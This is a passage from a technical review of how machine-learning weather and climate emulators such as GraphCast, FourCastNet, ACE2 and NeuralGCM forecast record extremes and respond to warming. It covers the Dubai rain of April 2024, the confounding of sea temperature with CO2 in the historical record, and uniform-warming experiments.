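g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the storm's center, V the speed of the wind around the center, g gravity and f a measure of the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Within about 200 km of the center, forecasts from the full network departed from it about as much as forecasts from the network trained without strong cyclones. So a network can predict intensity fairly well without satisfying the balance, and imposing it might not improve forecasts of unprecedented storms.

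The experiment tested only FourCastNet, an old model, and Sun and colleagues infer rather than show that other models would fail in the same way. The task was also harder than forecasting most real gray swans. Because the training data also excluded Category 3 and 4 storms, the network had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, while a real record storm might be only slightly stronger than the previous one. The network did go a few hectopascals beyond the limit of its training data, so a small amount of extrapolation may be possible.

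### Dubai's rain in April 2024

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport had 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. KUST Review's *After the storm* reports that a Khalifa University team found that warming had added moisture to the air and made the rain heavier.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learned models had forecast the storm. It compared their forecasts with ERA5, using rainfall averaged over a box 100 km across, so the totals are much smaller than those at single stations.

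| Around Dubai | Heaviest rain in 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Previous maximum in ERA5, 1979–2021 | 33 mm |
| April 2024 in ERA5 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, five days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, eight days ahead | About 41 mm |
| FuXi, one day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, five days ahead | About 25 mm |

AIFS also forecast the storm well up to eight days ahead, as did ECMWF's physics-based model. The learned models therefore matched existing forecasts for this storm but did not necessarily improve on them.

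The researchers distinguish two ways a network could do this. It could extrapolate from weaker storms around Dubai, or it could apply what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. Neither the wind nor the humidity at Dubai was unprecedented by itself, but together they carried more moisture northward than at any other time in the local record. Translocation was certainly possible, because ERA5 contains many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much moisture transport and as much rain or more.

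To test whether GraphCast relied on similar storms elsewhere, the researchers briefly retrained it with rainfall capped at 30 mm per 12 hours in all such storms outside a small region around Dubai. They left Dubai's data unchanged. The retrained model predicted only slightly more than 30 mm for April 2024. It still got the winds and pressure right, and its global accuracy over 72 dates in 2024 hardly changed.

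This is good evidence that storms elsewhere determine what GraphCast predicts for Dubai, but weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate. Besides lacking heavy rain, the altered data paired very wet, stormy states with falsely low rainfall, so the network learned a wrong rule and applied it. Deleting the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a cleaner test, but it would require training GraphCast from scratch, which the researchers considered too expensive.

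Translocation also has limits when a storm is extreme by global standards. The five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted 30 to 60 mm for them five days ahead, although its training data include a similar storm with 126 mm. So a model can predict an event poorly because it is rare, even if it isn't unprecedented. Blurring adds to the problem at longer lead times. FuXi's forecast for Dubai exceeded the old local record one day ahead but not five days ahead, and rarity can't explain the difference because both forecasts were for the same event.

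A regional physics-based model can add some of the local rain missing from data-driven forecasts. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a test on the July 2023 floods in northern China. A regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm rainfall 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied its boundary conditions, compared with three days ahead when a US physics-based model supplied them.

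### Record heat, cold and wind

Two case studies can't show how well models usually forecast records, so Zhang and colleagues tested them on all the records set in 2018 and 2020. They compared HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, with GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in both years and with FuXi in 2020. Over all days in 2020, most of the learned models forecast temperature more accurately than HRES, and all of them forecast wind more accurately. But HRES was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and smaller beyond five days.

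The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the previous record. Their temperature forecasts were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, staying too close to each location's previous extreme. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it tended to underestimate record heat and wind only slightly. The learned models also predicted too few records.

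Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison is unfair. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one of them. Suppose that temperatures at some place have a standard deviation of 5 K, and that a physics-based forecast varies just as much and has a correlation r with the outcome. On days that turn out x degrees above normal, it is too cool by (1 − r)x on average. A network with exactly the same information would shrink that forecast towards normal and be too cool by (1 − r²)x. With r = 0.9, the typical errors are:

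| | Physics-based forecast | Network with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.24 K | 2.18 K |
| Days 10 K above normal | 2.40 K | 2.73 K |

The network is more accurate overall than the model it is compared with but less accurate on extremes, even though both have exactly the same information. Its error also grows with the margin by which an event exceeds the training record. Zhang and colleagues found this same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove a failure to extrapolate.

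Blurring can't be the whole explanation, though. In this calculation the difference in bias is r(1 − r)x, which is close to zero when r is close to 1, as it is in short forecasts. Yet Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in short forecasts. They also varied the temperature at which a forecast counts as predicting a record, which partly compensates for forecasts that understate extremes, and HRES still correctly predicted more records for a given rate of false alarms. This second result is disputed, since Wessel and colleagues cite two studies that found the opposite after adjusting the forecasts statistically.

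Novelty may not be the whole explanation either. Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on analyses for 2016 to 2021. Its training data included the record-breaking events of 2020, yet it also forecast them less accurately than HRES. As with the heaviest rain, a few examples among millions may have had too little influence on the model's weights.

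The three studies suggest that how well a model forecasts an extreme depends more on how closely the event resembles one in the training data, from anywhere in the world, than on whether it breaks a local record. GraphCast's forecast of the Dubai storm, which resembled many others, went far beyond the local maximum. FourCastNet failed on Category 5 cyclones, which had no counterpart in the altered training data. The records of 2018 and 2020 were local, so many of them may have had similar events elsewhere, and the models typically fell short without failing completely. In a warming climate, learning from events elsewhere should help most where a region begins to have weather that another region already has. It can't help with the hottest heat waves in the hottest regions, or with cyclones stronger than any on record.

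### Have newer models closed the gap?

Some data-driven models now forecast record heat up to five days ahead better than a physics-based ensemble does. Wessel and colleagues tested two models that produce ensembles of possible outcomes, the operational version of GenCast and Google's WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and GenCast 21% better. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the data-driven ensembles.

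Part of this advantage arises because the physics-based ensemble's members are known to be too similar near the ground. A simple statistical correction reduced the share of records the ensemble missed to 9–16%, but improved its Brier score by only 14%.

Results for records depend heavily on the reference dataset. ERA5 has 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses have 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Measured against ERA5, the two learned models lost most of their lead, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble did better. The learned models did better again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither model was directly trained on. WeatherNext 2 scored 10 to 19% better for records, depending on the time of day. The evidence for the newer models is therefore strong, but it covers only one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues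 say it doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation.

Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated those winds, especially early in the forecast, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

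The training data may be largely responsible. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the two models' predicted wind speeds remained close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the sharper operational analyses. A storm's position is easier to predict because large-scale winds steer it, and those winds are seldom unusual. When they are unusual, learned models can predict position poorly too. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

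In a May press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, called physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events. The later results show that this claim is too broad for local heat records. The newer models remain largely untested on events with no counterpart anywhere in the training data, because most of the storms and heat waves in these comparisons resemble events in that data. Repeating the cyclone-removal experiment with a probabilistic model would be a direct test.

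### Estimating the odds of unseen extremes

Planners often need to know the probability of an extreme in any given year, rather than whether one will occur next week. An estimate of this probability based on k events has a relative error of about 1/√k. Forty years of weather contain about two 1-in-20-year heat waves, so the error is about 70%. An emulator can simulate 10,000 years in about a week. That simulation would contain about 100 1-in-100-year events, reducing the error to about 10% even for these rarer extremes.

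But that 10% measures only how precisely the run estimates the emulator's own odds. If the emulator learned the wrong odds from its 40 years of data, a longer run won't correct them. Sun and colleagues drew this conclusion from the cyclone experiment. If an emulator can't produce storms stronger than those in its training data, a run of any length will give such storms a probability of zero.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, could check how often an emulator produced extremes because they replaced the real atmosphere with PlaSim, a physics-based model fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers. They trained the emulator on 100 years of PlaSim output, ran it for 50,000 summers from the same starting states as PlaSim, and compared how often week-long heat waves occurred over France and the US Midwest in the two models.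 The emulator's frequencies were wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade, although its training data should have held around ten of them. Its frequency was correct for heat waves in France that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because the two models' frequency curves happened to cross there.

Here the emulator failed at temperatures well within the range of its training data, because both its average temperature and its variability were off. Better emulators might avoid these errors, since this one was deterministic and had no soil moisture. Still, the result shows that good short forecasts don't guarantee the right odds of extremes. The well-calibrated forecasts of record heat don't guarantee them either, because those forecasts started from real weather a few days before the event. In a free run, the emulator also has to produce the conditions that lead to a heat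 wave as often as they occur in nature.

The same emulator also helped estimate the odds of rare heat waves. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations side by side and paused them at intervals so that the emulator could forecast which ones were heading for a heat wave. An algorithm duplicated those and stopped some of the others, weighting the simulations so that the copies did not inflate the odds. The resulting estimates matched those from the 50,000 summers for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. The method reduced computation by a factor of about ten to more than a hundred for the rarest events, depending on the region and the measure. A poor forecast from the emulator makes the search less efficient, but the heat waves themselves come from PlaSim, the physics-based model, so the estimated odds can be no more realistic than PlaSim is.

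Some evidence suggests that learned models can at least produce plausible extremes stronger than any in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a suitable test of StormGen, a rainfall generator. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, then had StormGen generate 32 continuations of each storm from its first hours of rain. This tests whether a model can reach such extremes when started from a real storm, but not whether it would produce them at the right rate without that starting point.

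Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used the hybrid NeuralGCM to search for a dangerous storm. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, and made small changes to the weather two days before landfall, refining them 1,000 times to make the pressure at the US mid-Atlantic coast as low as possible. The altered storm turned sharply west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and deepened to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. On a grid four times as fine, it still reached 929 hPa. Even that grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core, so the exact pressure is unreliable.

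Hakim and Agrawal then made 1,000 random changes of about the same size, and none produced a similar storm. An emergency planner could use this storm as a worst case, but an insurer couldn't use it to set a price because the search doesn't estimate how likely the storm is.

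## Why historical data do not determine the response to warming

The probabilities an emulator learns from today's weather apply to a warmer world only if it responds correctly to whatever causes the warming. Historical data do not determine the correct response. Over the past 80 years the sea surface warmed while CO2 rose, so an emulator can link the warming of the air to either one and fit the record equally well. Emulators that reproduce the past similarly can therefore give very different projections of the future.

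### Two inputs that rose together

A model with only two inputs is enough to show the problem. Let T be the change in air temperature since some starting year, S the change in SST, and C the change in CO2, in units that make C rise exactly in step with S. Suppose that in truth T = S, so CO2 has no effect on the air except through the ocean. A modeler who doesn't know this fits

T = αS + βC

to the record. Since C = S in every year, the formula reduces to T = (α + β)S, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The weights matter only when one input changes without the other.

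| Weight on SST (α) | Weight on CO2 (β) | Error on the record | SST raised by 4 K, CO2 fixed | CO2 raised by 4 units, SST fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 0 | None | 4 K | 0 K |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | None | 1.2 K | 2.8 K |
| 0 | 1 | None | 0 K | 4 K |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | None | 6 K | −2 K |

More years of the same kind of data wouldn't help. Testing on a withheld decade in which both inputs keep rising together wouldn't help either, because all four models would pass.

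In this example, chance decides which weights come out of training. The two inputs are identical, so the gradient of the loss is the same for both weights, and every training step changes them by the same amount. The difference α − β therefore never moves from its random starting value. If training starts from α₀ and β₀, it ends at

α = (1 + α₀ − β₀)/2

and the predicted warming for an ocean 4 K warmer is 2(1 + α₀ − β₀) K. Starting from zero gives 2 K, half the true answer. Real networks aren't linear, but they also start from random weights.

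In the real record, SST and CO2 are not perfectly correlated, because El Niño moves SST up and down from year to year while CO2 rises smoothly. A regression can therefore separate their effects, but if the correlation between them is r, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be for uncorrelated inputs. That factor is 3.2 for r = 0.95 and 7.1 for r = 0.99.

SST changes also have different spatial patterns. El Niño mainly warms the tropical Pacific, whereas the long-term warming covers most of the ocean. Year-to-year fluctuations therefore contain plenty of information about how the atmosphere responds to the El Niño pattern, but little about how it responds to ocean-wide warming, which in the historical record always came with higher CO2. This may be why ACE2 reproduces the atmosphere's response to El Niño well but still gets the cause of the long-term trend wrong.

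### ACE2 with the CO2 held fixed

Clark and colleagues tested this directly on ACE2-SHiELD, the copy of ACE2 trained on SHiELD output. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with less CO2, but SHiELD can be run with any combination of SST and CO2, and its output shows what ACE2-SHiELD should produce. They started both models in 1979, let SST rise as observed and kept CO2 at its 1979 level.

From 1980 to 2020, the global near-surface temperature in ACE2-SHiELD rose by only about 0.3 K. Clark and colleagues conclude that the network gives CO2 too much weight and SST too little. In ERA5, warming over the ocean contributed 0.24 K to global warming between 1981 and 2014, or about 0.3 K over 40 years at the same rate. This rough calculation suggests that nearly all the warming in ACE2-SHiELD could have occurred over the ocean, with hardly any over land.

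In the same run, the temperature of the stratosphere stayed roughly constant, as it should have, because more CO2 cools the stratosphere and CO2 was fixed. The network had linked the temperature trends in the stratosphere and near the surface to CO2, which was correct only for the stratosphere. The historical data would have fitted the opposite attribution just as well.

ACE2-SOM, the version coupled to a slab ocean, shows the same fault on a larger scale. It was trained on settled climates at one, two and four times the 1997 level of CO2, so each CO2 level in its training data was paired with a single climate. When Clark and colleagues suddenly quadrupled CO2, the lower atmosphere in ACE2-SOM reached the settled climate for that level within about 90 days, although the ocean had barely begun to warm. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warmed only gradually.

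In those 90 days, the water in ACE2-SOM's atmosphere increased by almost 10 mm, compared with a present-day average of about 24 mm. Evaporation rose only modestly, so the corrector that balances the water budget cut rainfall to account for the extra moisture. Global rainfall fell by nearly 1 mm per day at first, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD. Enforcing a balanced water budget can therefore make rainfall badly wrong when another part of the prediction is wrong.

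A network can't learn the effect of an input that never varies. Watt-Meyer and colleagues took an earlier version of ACE, trained on SST that repeated the same seasonal cycle every year, and gave it the observed SST since 1940. The model failed to reproduce the warming and moistening of the air over those decades.

### Supplying CO2 or withholding it

AIMIP left CO2 out of the inputs so that networks couldn't use it to identify the date. A concentration of 363 ppm, for example, corresponds to 1997, when one of the strongest El Niños on record began. A network as large as ACE2, which has 450 million weights, could learn to associate that concentration with that year's weather. The association would improve its training score but would be useless at 500 ppm, which does not occur in the record.

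Without CO2 as an input, however, ACE2.1-ERA5 missed much of the warming trend that the original ACE2 reproduces. Henn and colleagues consider the missing input the likely cause. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing CO2, because they also changed the network's normalization layers and trained it only on data from 1979 to 2008, whereas the original's training data reach back to 1940. But their explanation fits the fixed-CO2 test well, because if ACE2 had learned the trend mainly from CO2, removing CO2 should remove most of the trend.

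Even a network that reproduces the warming trend without CO2 as an input learns a false relation. In the physics-based runs that Baxter and colleagues compared, SST alone produced about two-thirds of the land warming, so the true weights for land are about two-thirds for SST and one-third for greenhouse gases and other outside influences. To match the full warming, a network that receives only SST has to give it a weight of 1, which is about 50% too high. It would then overestimate land warming if SST rose while CO2 stayed fixed, and it wouldn't respond at all if CO2 rose while SST stayed fixed. It would also have to attribute the cooling of the stratosphere to warmer seas.

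Withholding CO2 gives a network a better chance of learning the response to SST, and several AIMIP models, including NeuralGCM, followed the recent warming without CO2 as an input. A network can still infer the date from SST, however, since cBottle apparently recognized individual months from their SST maps. How long a model without CO2 stays reliable also depends on future emissions, because methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols can vary independently of CO2, as Clark and colleagues point out.

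Neither choice is satisfactory for a model trained only on the historical record. One alternative is to train on physics-based simulations that vary SST and CO2 independently, but the network then also learns the errors of the physics-based model.

### Persistence in place of cause

Gavin Schmidt writes in his November 2026 review that weather emulators learn to rely on persistence because today's temperature is usually a good forecast of tomorrow's. If someone suddenly raises the ocean temperature, an emulator tends to leave the air temperature unchanged, whereas a physics-based model would warm the air. Schmidt attributes this to emulators learning correlations rather than physics.

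A simple case shows how such an error can escape training. Let T be the air temperature over some piece of land and S the temperature of the nearby sea, both as departures from their long-term averages. Suppose that each six-hour step really closes 1% of the gap between them, and that the network has learned only half of the sea's effect:

truth: T(next) = 0.99T + 0.01S

network: T(next) = 0.99T + 0.005S

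When the sea is 0.3 K warmer than average, the network's error after one step is 0.0015 K, far too small to matter among ordinary forecast errors. But if the sea temperature anomaly S changes lastingly, the true land temperature anomaly T settles at S, while the network's settles at 0.5S. An ocean 4 K warmer would therefore warm the land by 4 K, but the network would predict only 2 K.

This example does not involve CO2, and the data contain enough information to find the right weight. But as with the slow wind cycles, finding it barely lowers the training loss. Longer training rollouts might correct such an error, but they can't separate the effects of two inputs that always change together.

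### What past fluctuations can reveal

The case against historical data is weaker than it may seem so far, because a system's natural fluctuations contain information about how it would respond to a push. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem makes this exact. For a single variable x with a bell-shaped distribution of variance σ², the average response after a time t to a small push at time 0, per unit of push, is

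R(t) = ⟨x(t) · x(0)⟩ / σ²

where the angle brackets mean a long-term average. This is just the correlation between x now and x a time t later. If warm spells typically fade by half in ten days, a small artificial warming will also fade by half in ten days. For exponential decay, a steady heating of 0.1 K per day would then raise the temperature by about 1.4 K in the end. Nobody has to apply the heating to find that out.

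The theorem needs a long record, a small push and a complete description of the system's state. Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, examined what happens to neural networks when the description is incomplete. He used a system of three variables with the same basic structure as the equations for large-scale flow:

dx₁ = (L₁₁x₁ + L₁₂x₂ + L₁₃x₃ + I·x₁x₂) dt

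dx₂ = (−L₁₂x₁ − I·x₁² − γ₂x₂/ε) dt + (σ₂/√ε) dW₂

dx₃ = (−L₁₃x₁ − γ₃x₃/ε) dt + (σ₃/√ε) dW₃

The terms with L and I couple the variables, the terms with γ represent friction, and dW₂ and dW₃ are random forcing. A small ε makes x₂ and x₃ change much faster than x₁, just as weather changes faster than the ocean.

With ε = 1, Falasca trained a network on all three variables over ten million time steps. The network reproduced the variables' usual statistics. When subjected to a gradually increasing force that was absent from the training data, it also reproduced the change in the average correctly and the change in variance fairly closely. A linear model trained on the same data approximately reproduced the change in the average but showed no change in variance.

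Falasca then set ε = 0.01 and gave the network only the slow variable x₁, with random noise representing the two missing variables. With noise of constant strength, the network got both the usual statistics and the response wrong. Letting the noise strength depend on x₁ corrected the statistics, but the response to a push still faded too slowly. The response came close to the true one as well only after he averaged the training data over ten steps, which smoothed out the fastest fluctuations. A model can therefore match the past statistics of a system and still respond wrongly to a push, even with practically unlimited data.

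Falasca also chose x₁ knowing that it was the slow variable, and argues that a network given only x₂ or x₃ could not have worked. For the real climate, nobody knows in advance which variables are sufficient. ACE2, for example, leaves out soil moisture.

In his second experiment, he trained a small network on 600 years of a physics-based simulation with constant CO2. The network predicted the energy flow at the top of the atmosphere from 20 large-scale patterns of sea surface temperature (SST). He then gave it the SST from a simulation in which CO2 rises by 1% a year. The predicted energy flow changed by −0.034 W/m² per year, compared with −0.043 in the physics-based model, so the network had learned most, but not all, of the effect of warmer seas from natural fluctuations alone.

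The training run contained no information about the direct effect of CO2 because its CO2 never changed, so Falasca had to subtract that effect from the physics-based result, using a standard formula, before making the comparison. The run was also more than seven times as long as ERA5.

### Does error grow with distance from the training data?

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, measured how errors grow as conditions move away from those in training. They used the energy distance, which compares two sets of data X and Y:

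ED = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are random states from the first set, Y and Y′ are random states from the second, ‖X − Y‖ is the distance between X and Y, and E is the average. The energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For two bell curves of standard deviation 1, it is 0.54 when their centers are one unit apart and 1.94 when they are two units apart.

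Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested networks that supply the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes to a physics-based model, as the learned part of a hybrid model does. Their data came from ten years of a simulation with an unchanging climate, so they used the seasons as a stand-in for climate change. They trained each of seven network designs three times for every combination of four regions and four seasons, which gave 336 networks. They then tested each network on the other three seasons in its region.

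Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so each network's error was divided by the error of a network trained on the season being predicted. This ratio tended to grow with energy distance in every region and for every design. The correlation between the distance and the logarithm of the ratio was 0.34 to 0.54, depending on the design, so distance explains only about 12 to 29% of the variation.

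A single distance from the training data can be misleading about a particular output. Networks trained on December to February predicted radiation at the surface better in spring than in autumn, although spring was farther from winter by energy distance. The main reason was the downward heat radiation from the sky, which depends mostly on temperature and humidity, and spring was closer to winter in those two variables.

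It is less certain whether seasons are a good stand-in for climate change. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 200 simple networks to estimate monthly rainfall in ERA5. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better on an unfamiliar season also performed better on 2019 to 2025 after training on 1979 to 1988. This supports using seasons to choose between designs. But a simulation with a steady climate can't show whether a network separates the effects of SST and CO2.

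Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, tested a different kind of emulator on projections of the future. It predicts monthly temperature and rainfall from the amounts of CO2, methane, sulfur dioxide and soot, without simulating the weather. They trained three networks on simulations of 1850 to 2014 by two physics-based climate models. U-Net and ConvLSTM are fairly simple designs. The third, ClimaX, is a foundation model, a large network that its developers first trained on a broad collection of climate simulations. The table gives the change in error from withheld historical months to the future projections.

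| Test data | Temperature, simpler networks | Temperature, ClimaX | Rainfall, simpler networks | Rainfall, ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | −3.6 to −1.3% | +2.6 to +4.8% | +0.4 to +2.3% | +2.8 to +5.2% |
| Low emissions, to 2100 | −4.2 to −1.9% | +4.2 to +4.6% | +1.9 to +4.2% | +4.0 to +4.8% |
| High emissions, to 2100 | −4.6 to −2.7% | +6.3 to +8.2% | +3.5 to +7.2% | +6.9 to +8.4% |

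These changes are small, but all three networks were already inaccurate on the historical period, so they had little accuracy to lose. Their historical errors were 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. The largest increase in ClimaX's rainfall error was 0.067, from 0.793 to 0.860, or about 8%. The same increase would make an emulator with an error of 0.25 about 27% worse.

ClimaX had the lowest error throughout despite its larger percentage changes, so the results don't show that simpler networks are safer. Rainfall predictions got worse in every test, even where temperature predictions improved, so an emulator that passes a test on future temperature could still fail on rainfall.

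### What carries over to a warmer climate

Some of what a network learns from the past does hold in any climate. The best example is the relation between temperature and humidity. The pressure of water vapor in saturated air, eₛ, follows the Clausius–Clapeyron relation,

d(ln eₛ)/dT = L/(R_v T²)

where L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, R_v the gas constant of water vapor and T the temperature in kelvin. It gives an increase of about 7% per degree near freezing and 6% at 30 °C. The historical record covers this whole range many times over, so a network has every opportunity to learn the curve. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues make the general point that physical laws are the same in every season and in every future climate, and only the mix of conditions changes. Their own results show, however, that networks often fail to learn a relation that carries over even when one exists.

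Northern land warms by tens of degrees between January and July while CO2 hardly changes, so the seasons provide far more variation in surface temperature independent of CO2 than El Niño does. But sunlight also changes with the seasons, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of surface temperature. Aurora's response to a false date suggests that a network can learn summer conditions from the calendar without learning how warm surfaces heat the air.

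Models can also learn about warmer conditions from regions that are already warm. The same transfer between regions helped GraphCast forecast the Dubai storm. If Germany warmed by 4 K, its air would be about as warm as northern Italy's is today. Such transfer should work best when the network takes in one column of air at a time, as the learned part of NeuralGCM does, because each column may have a close match somewhere in the record. For an emulator that takes in the whole globe at once, the combination of a warmer Germany, a warmer Italy and a warmer tropical ocean is a new input. This could be one reason NeuralGCM followed the historical warming so well, but the AIMIP models differ in too many ways to be sure.

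Transfer from warmer regions can't help in the tropics, where large areas of ocean are already close to 30 °C and would, after 4 K of warming, be warmer than almost any open sea today. CO2 concentration is also nearly the same everywhere, so no region provides an example of high CO2. Knowing that warmer air can hold more water is not enough to predict global rainfall, because rainfall also depends on how quickly the atmosphere loses heat by radiation, and CO2 slows that loss. In SHiELD, quadrupling CO2 reduces global rainfall at first, before the sea has warmed.

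## How models respond to a warmer ocean

The standard way to test a model's response to warming is to raise SST by the same amount everywhere, usually 2 or 4 K, and leave sunlight, CO2 and sea ice unchanged. Modelers run the model once with the normal ocean and once with the warmer one, then subtract the first run's average climate from the second's. They have done this with physics-based models for decades, because the experiment is easy to set up and the atmosphere adjusts quickly. The test is hard for a model trained on ERA5, because SST and CO2 rose together in the training data, while only SST rises in the experiment.

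### What physics predicts

Land should warm more than the sea. In the tropics, winds quickly even out temperature differences several kilometers up, so the air at that height warms about as much over land as over the nearby ocean. Over the ocean, rising air is moist, and its water vapor releases heat as it condenses. Warmer air holds more vapor and so releases more heat, which makes the warming increase with height. If the sea surface warms by 2 K, the air 5 km up might warm by 3 K. Over dry land, little vapor condenses in the lowest few kilometers, so rising air cools by 9.8 K per kilometer regardless of its temperature. If the air at 5 km warms by 3 K, the land surface must therefore warm by about 3 K too.

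The same release of heat warms the air 10 to 15 km above the tropics the most. That air warms by about 2 K for each 1 K rise in sea surface temperature in the seven physics-based models that *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) uses as a reference.

Global rainfall should increase by about 3% per kelvin of warming, less than half the rate at which the air's capacity for water vapor grows. Condensation heats the atmosphere, so rainfall can increase only as fast as the atmosphere can radiate away the extra heat. Rain of 3 mm per day releases about 87 W/m², so 3% more rain would require the atmosphere to lose another 2.6 W/m².

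This has a consequence for the winds. Rainfall P is roughly the mass of air M that rises through the cloud base each day times the water vapor q in each kilogram of it:

P = M · q

If q grows by 7% and P by 3%, M must shrink by about 4%. The tropical overturning should therefore slow as the climate warms, although its strength also depends on other things. A warmer planet should also lose more energy to space.

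### An ocean 2 K warmer

Zhang (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature*, ran this experiment with ACE2, cBottle and the version of NeuralGCM that predicts rainfall. The study compared them with AM4, a physics-based atmosphere model from NOAA. Each model ran for ten years with the normal ocean and ten years with an ocean 2 K warmer. Sea surface temperatures repeated the same average annual cycle every year, so El Niño did not add noise.

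| Response to 2 K | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Warms more than the sea | Warms more than the sea | Warms in some places, cools in others | Warms too little |
| Air high above the tropics | Warms most | Warms most | Warms about as much as near the surface | Warms about as much as near the surface |
| Average rainfall | About 3% more per kelvin | Similar | Similar | Similar |
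| Extreme tropical rainfall, per kelvin | +4.6% | +3.8% | +3.1% | +4.5% |
| High-level westerly winds | Strengthen | Strengthen | Bands of both signs | Bands of both signs |
| Heat radiated to space | Increases | No output | Increases less | Increases less |

The global average temperature in AM4 rises by more than the 2 K imposed on the ocean, because land warms more than the sea. It also rises by more than 2 K in NeuralGCM, judging by the air temperature at 1000 hPa, since that version does not output two-meter temperature. In ACE2 and cBottle it rises by less than 2 K, and ACE2 cools at high latitudes. cBottle, which predicts sea ice instead of receiving it as input, warms strongly near the poles, probably because it removes ice when the sea is warmer. The SST it predicts rises by less than the 2 K added to its input SST.

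The rainfall results are surprisingly good for models that get the temperature so wrong. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also reproduce the geographical pattern. Wet regions should become wetter and dry ones drier, because the same winds carry more vapor from one to the other. The expected change in precipitation minus evaporation is roughly

Δ(P − E) = 0.07 · ΔT · (P − E)

so 2 K of warming should strengthen the existing contrast by 14%. Both models follow this formula about as well as AM4 does, and like AM4 they also extend the subtropical dry zones toward the poles. (cBottle has no output for evaporation.)

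Zhang looked for the reason in the relation between tropical rainfall and the total water vapor in the column of air above. In today's climate, rain is usually weak until the column holds about 50 mm of water, then increases steeply. In a warmer climate that threshold should rise, because warmer air needs more vapor to approach saturation. It rises by about 10 mm in NeuralGCM, close to the shift in AM4, but by less in ACE2 and cBottle. Rain therefore starts too easily in those two models, which raises their total rainfall. But in the very wettest columns, all three learned models increase rain less than AM4 does, which lowers the total. The correct global total is partly a result of these errors cancelling, and they might not cancel with a warmer ocean or in a different region.

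Extreme rainfall, defined here as the wettest day in a thousand (about one day in three years), increases in every model, but by less than the 6 to 7% per kelvin that the growth in water vapor alone would produce. cBottle's percentage increase is closest to AM4's, but its extremes in the present climate are the weakest of the four.

The winds separate the hybrid from the emulators most clearly. Outside the tropics, the westerly wind u increases with height z wherever temperature T falls toward the pole:

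f · ∂u/∂z = −(g/T) · ∂T/∂y

where y is the distance northward, g gravity and f a measure of the Earth's rotation. If the air high above the tropics warms most, the contrast with higher latitudes grows and the upper westerlies must strengthen. NeuralGCM's solver contains the equations behind this balance, so once its learned part has warmed the tropical air correctly, the jets follow. ACE2 and cBottle predict wind and temperature as separate outputs, and their winds change in bands about 10 degrees of latitude wide that bear no clear relation to the existing jets.

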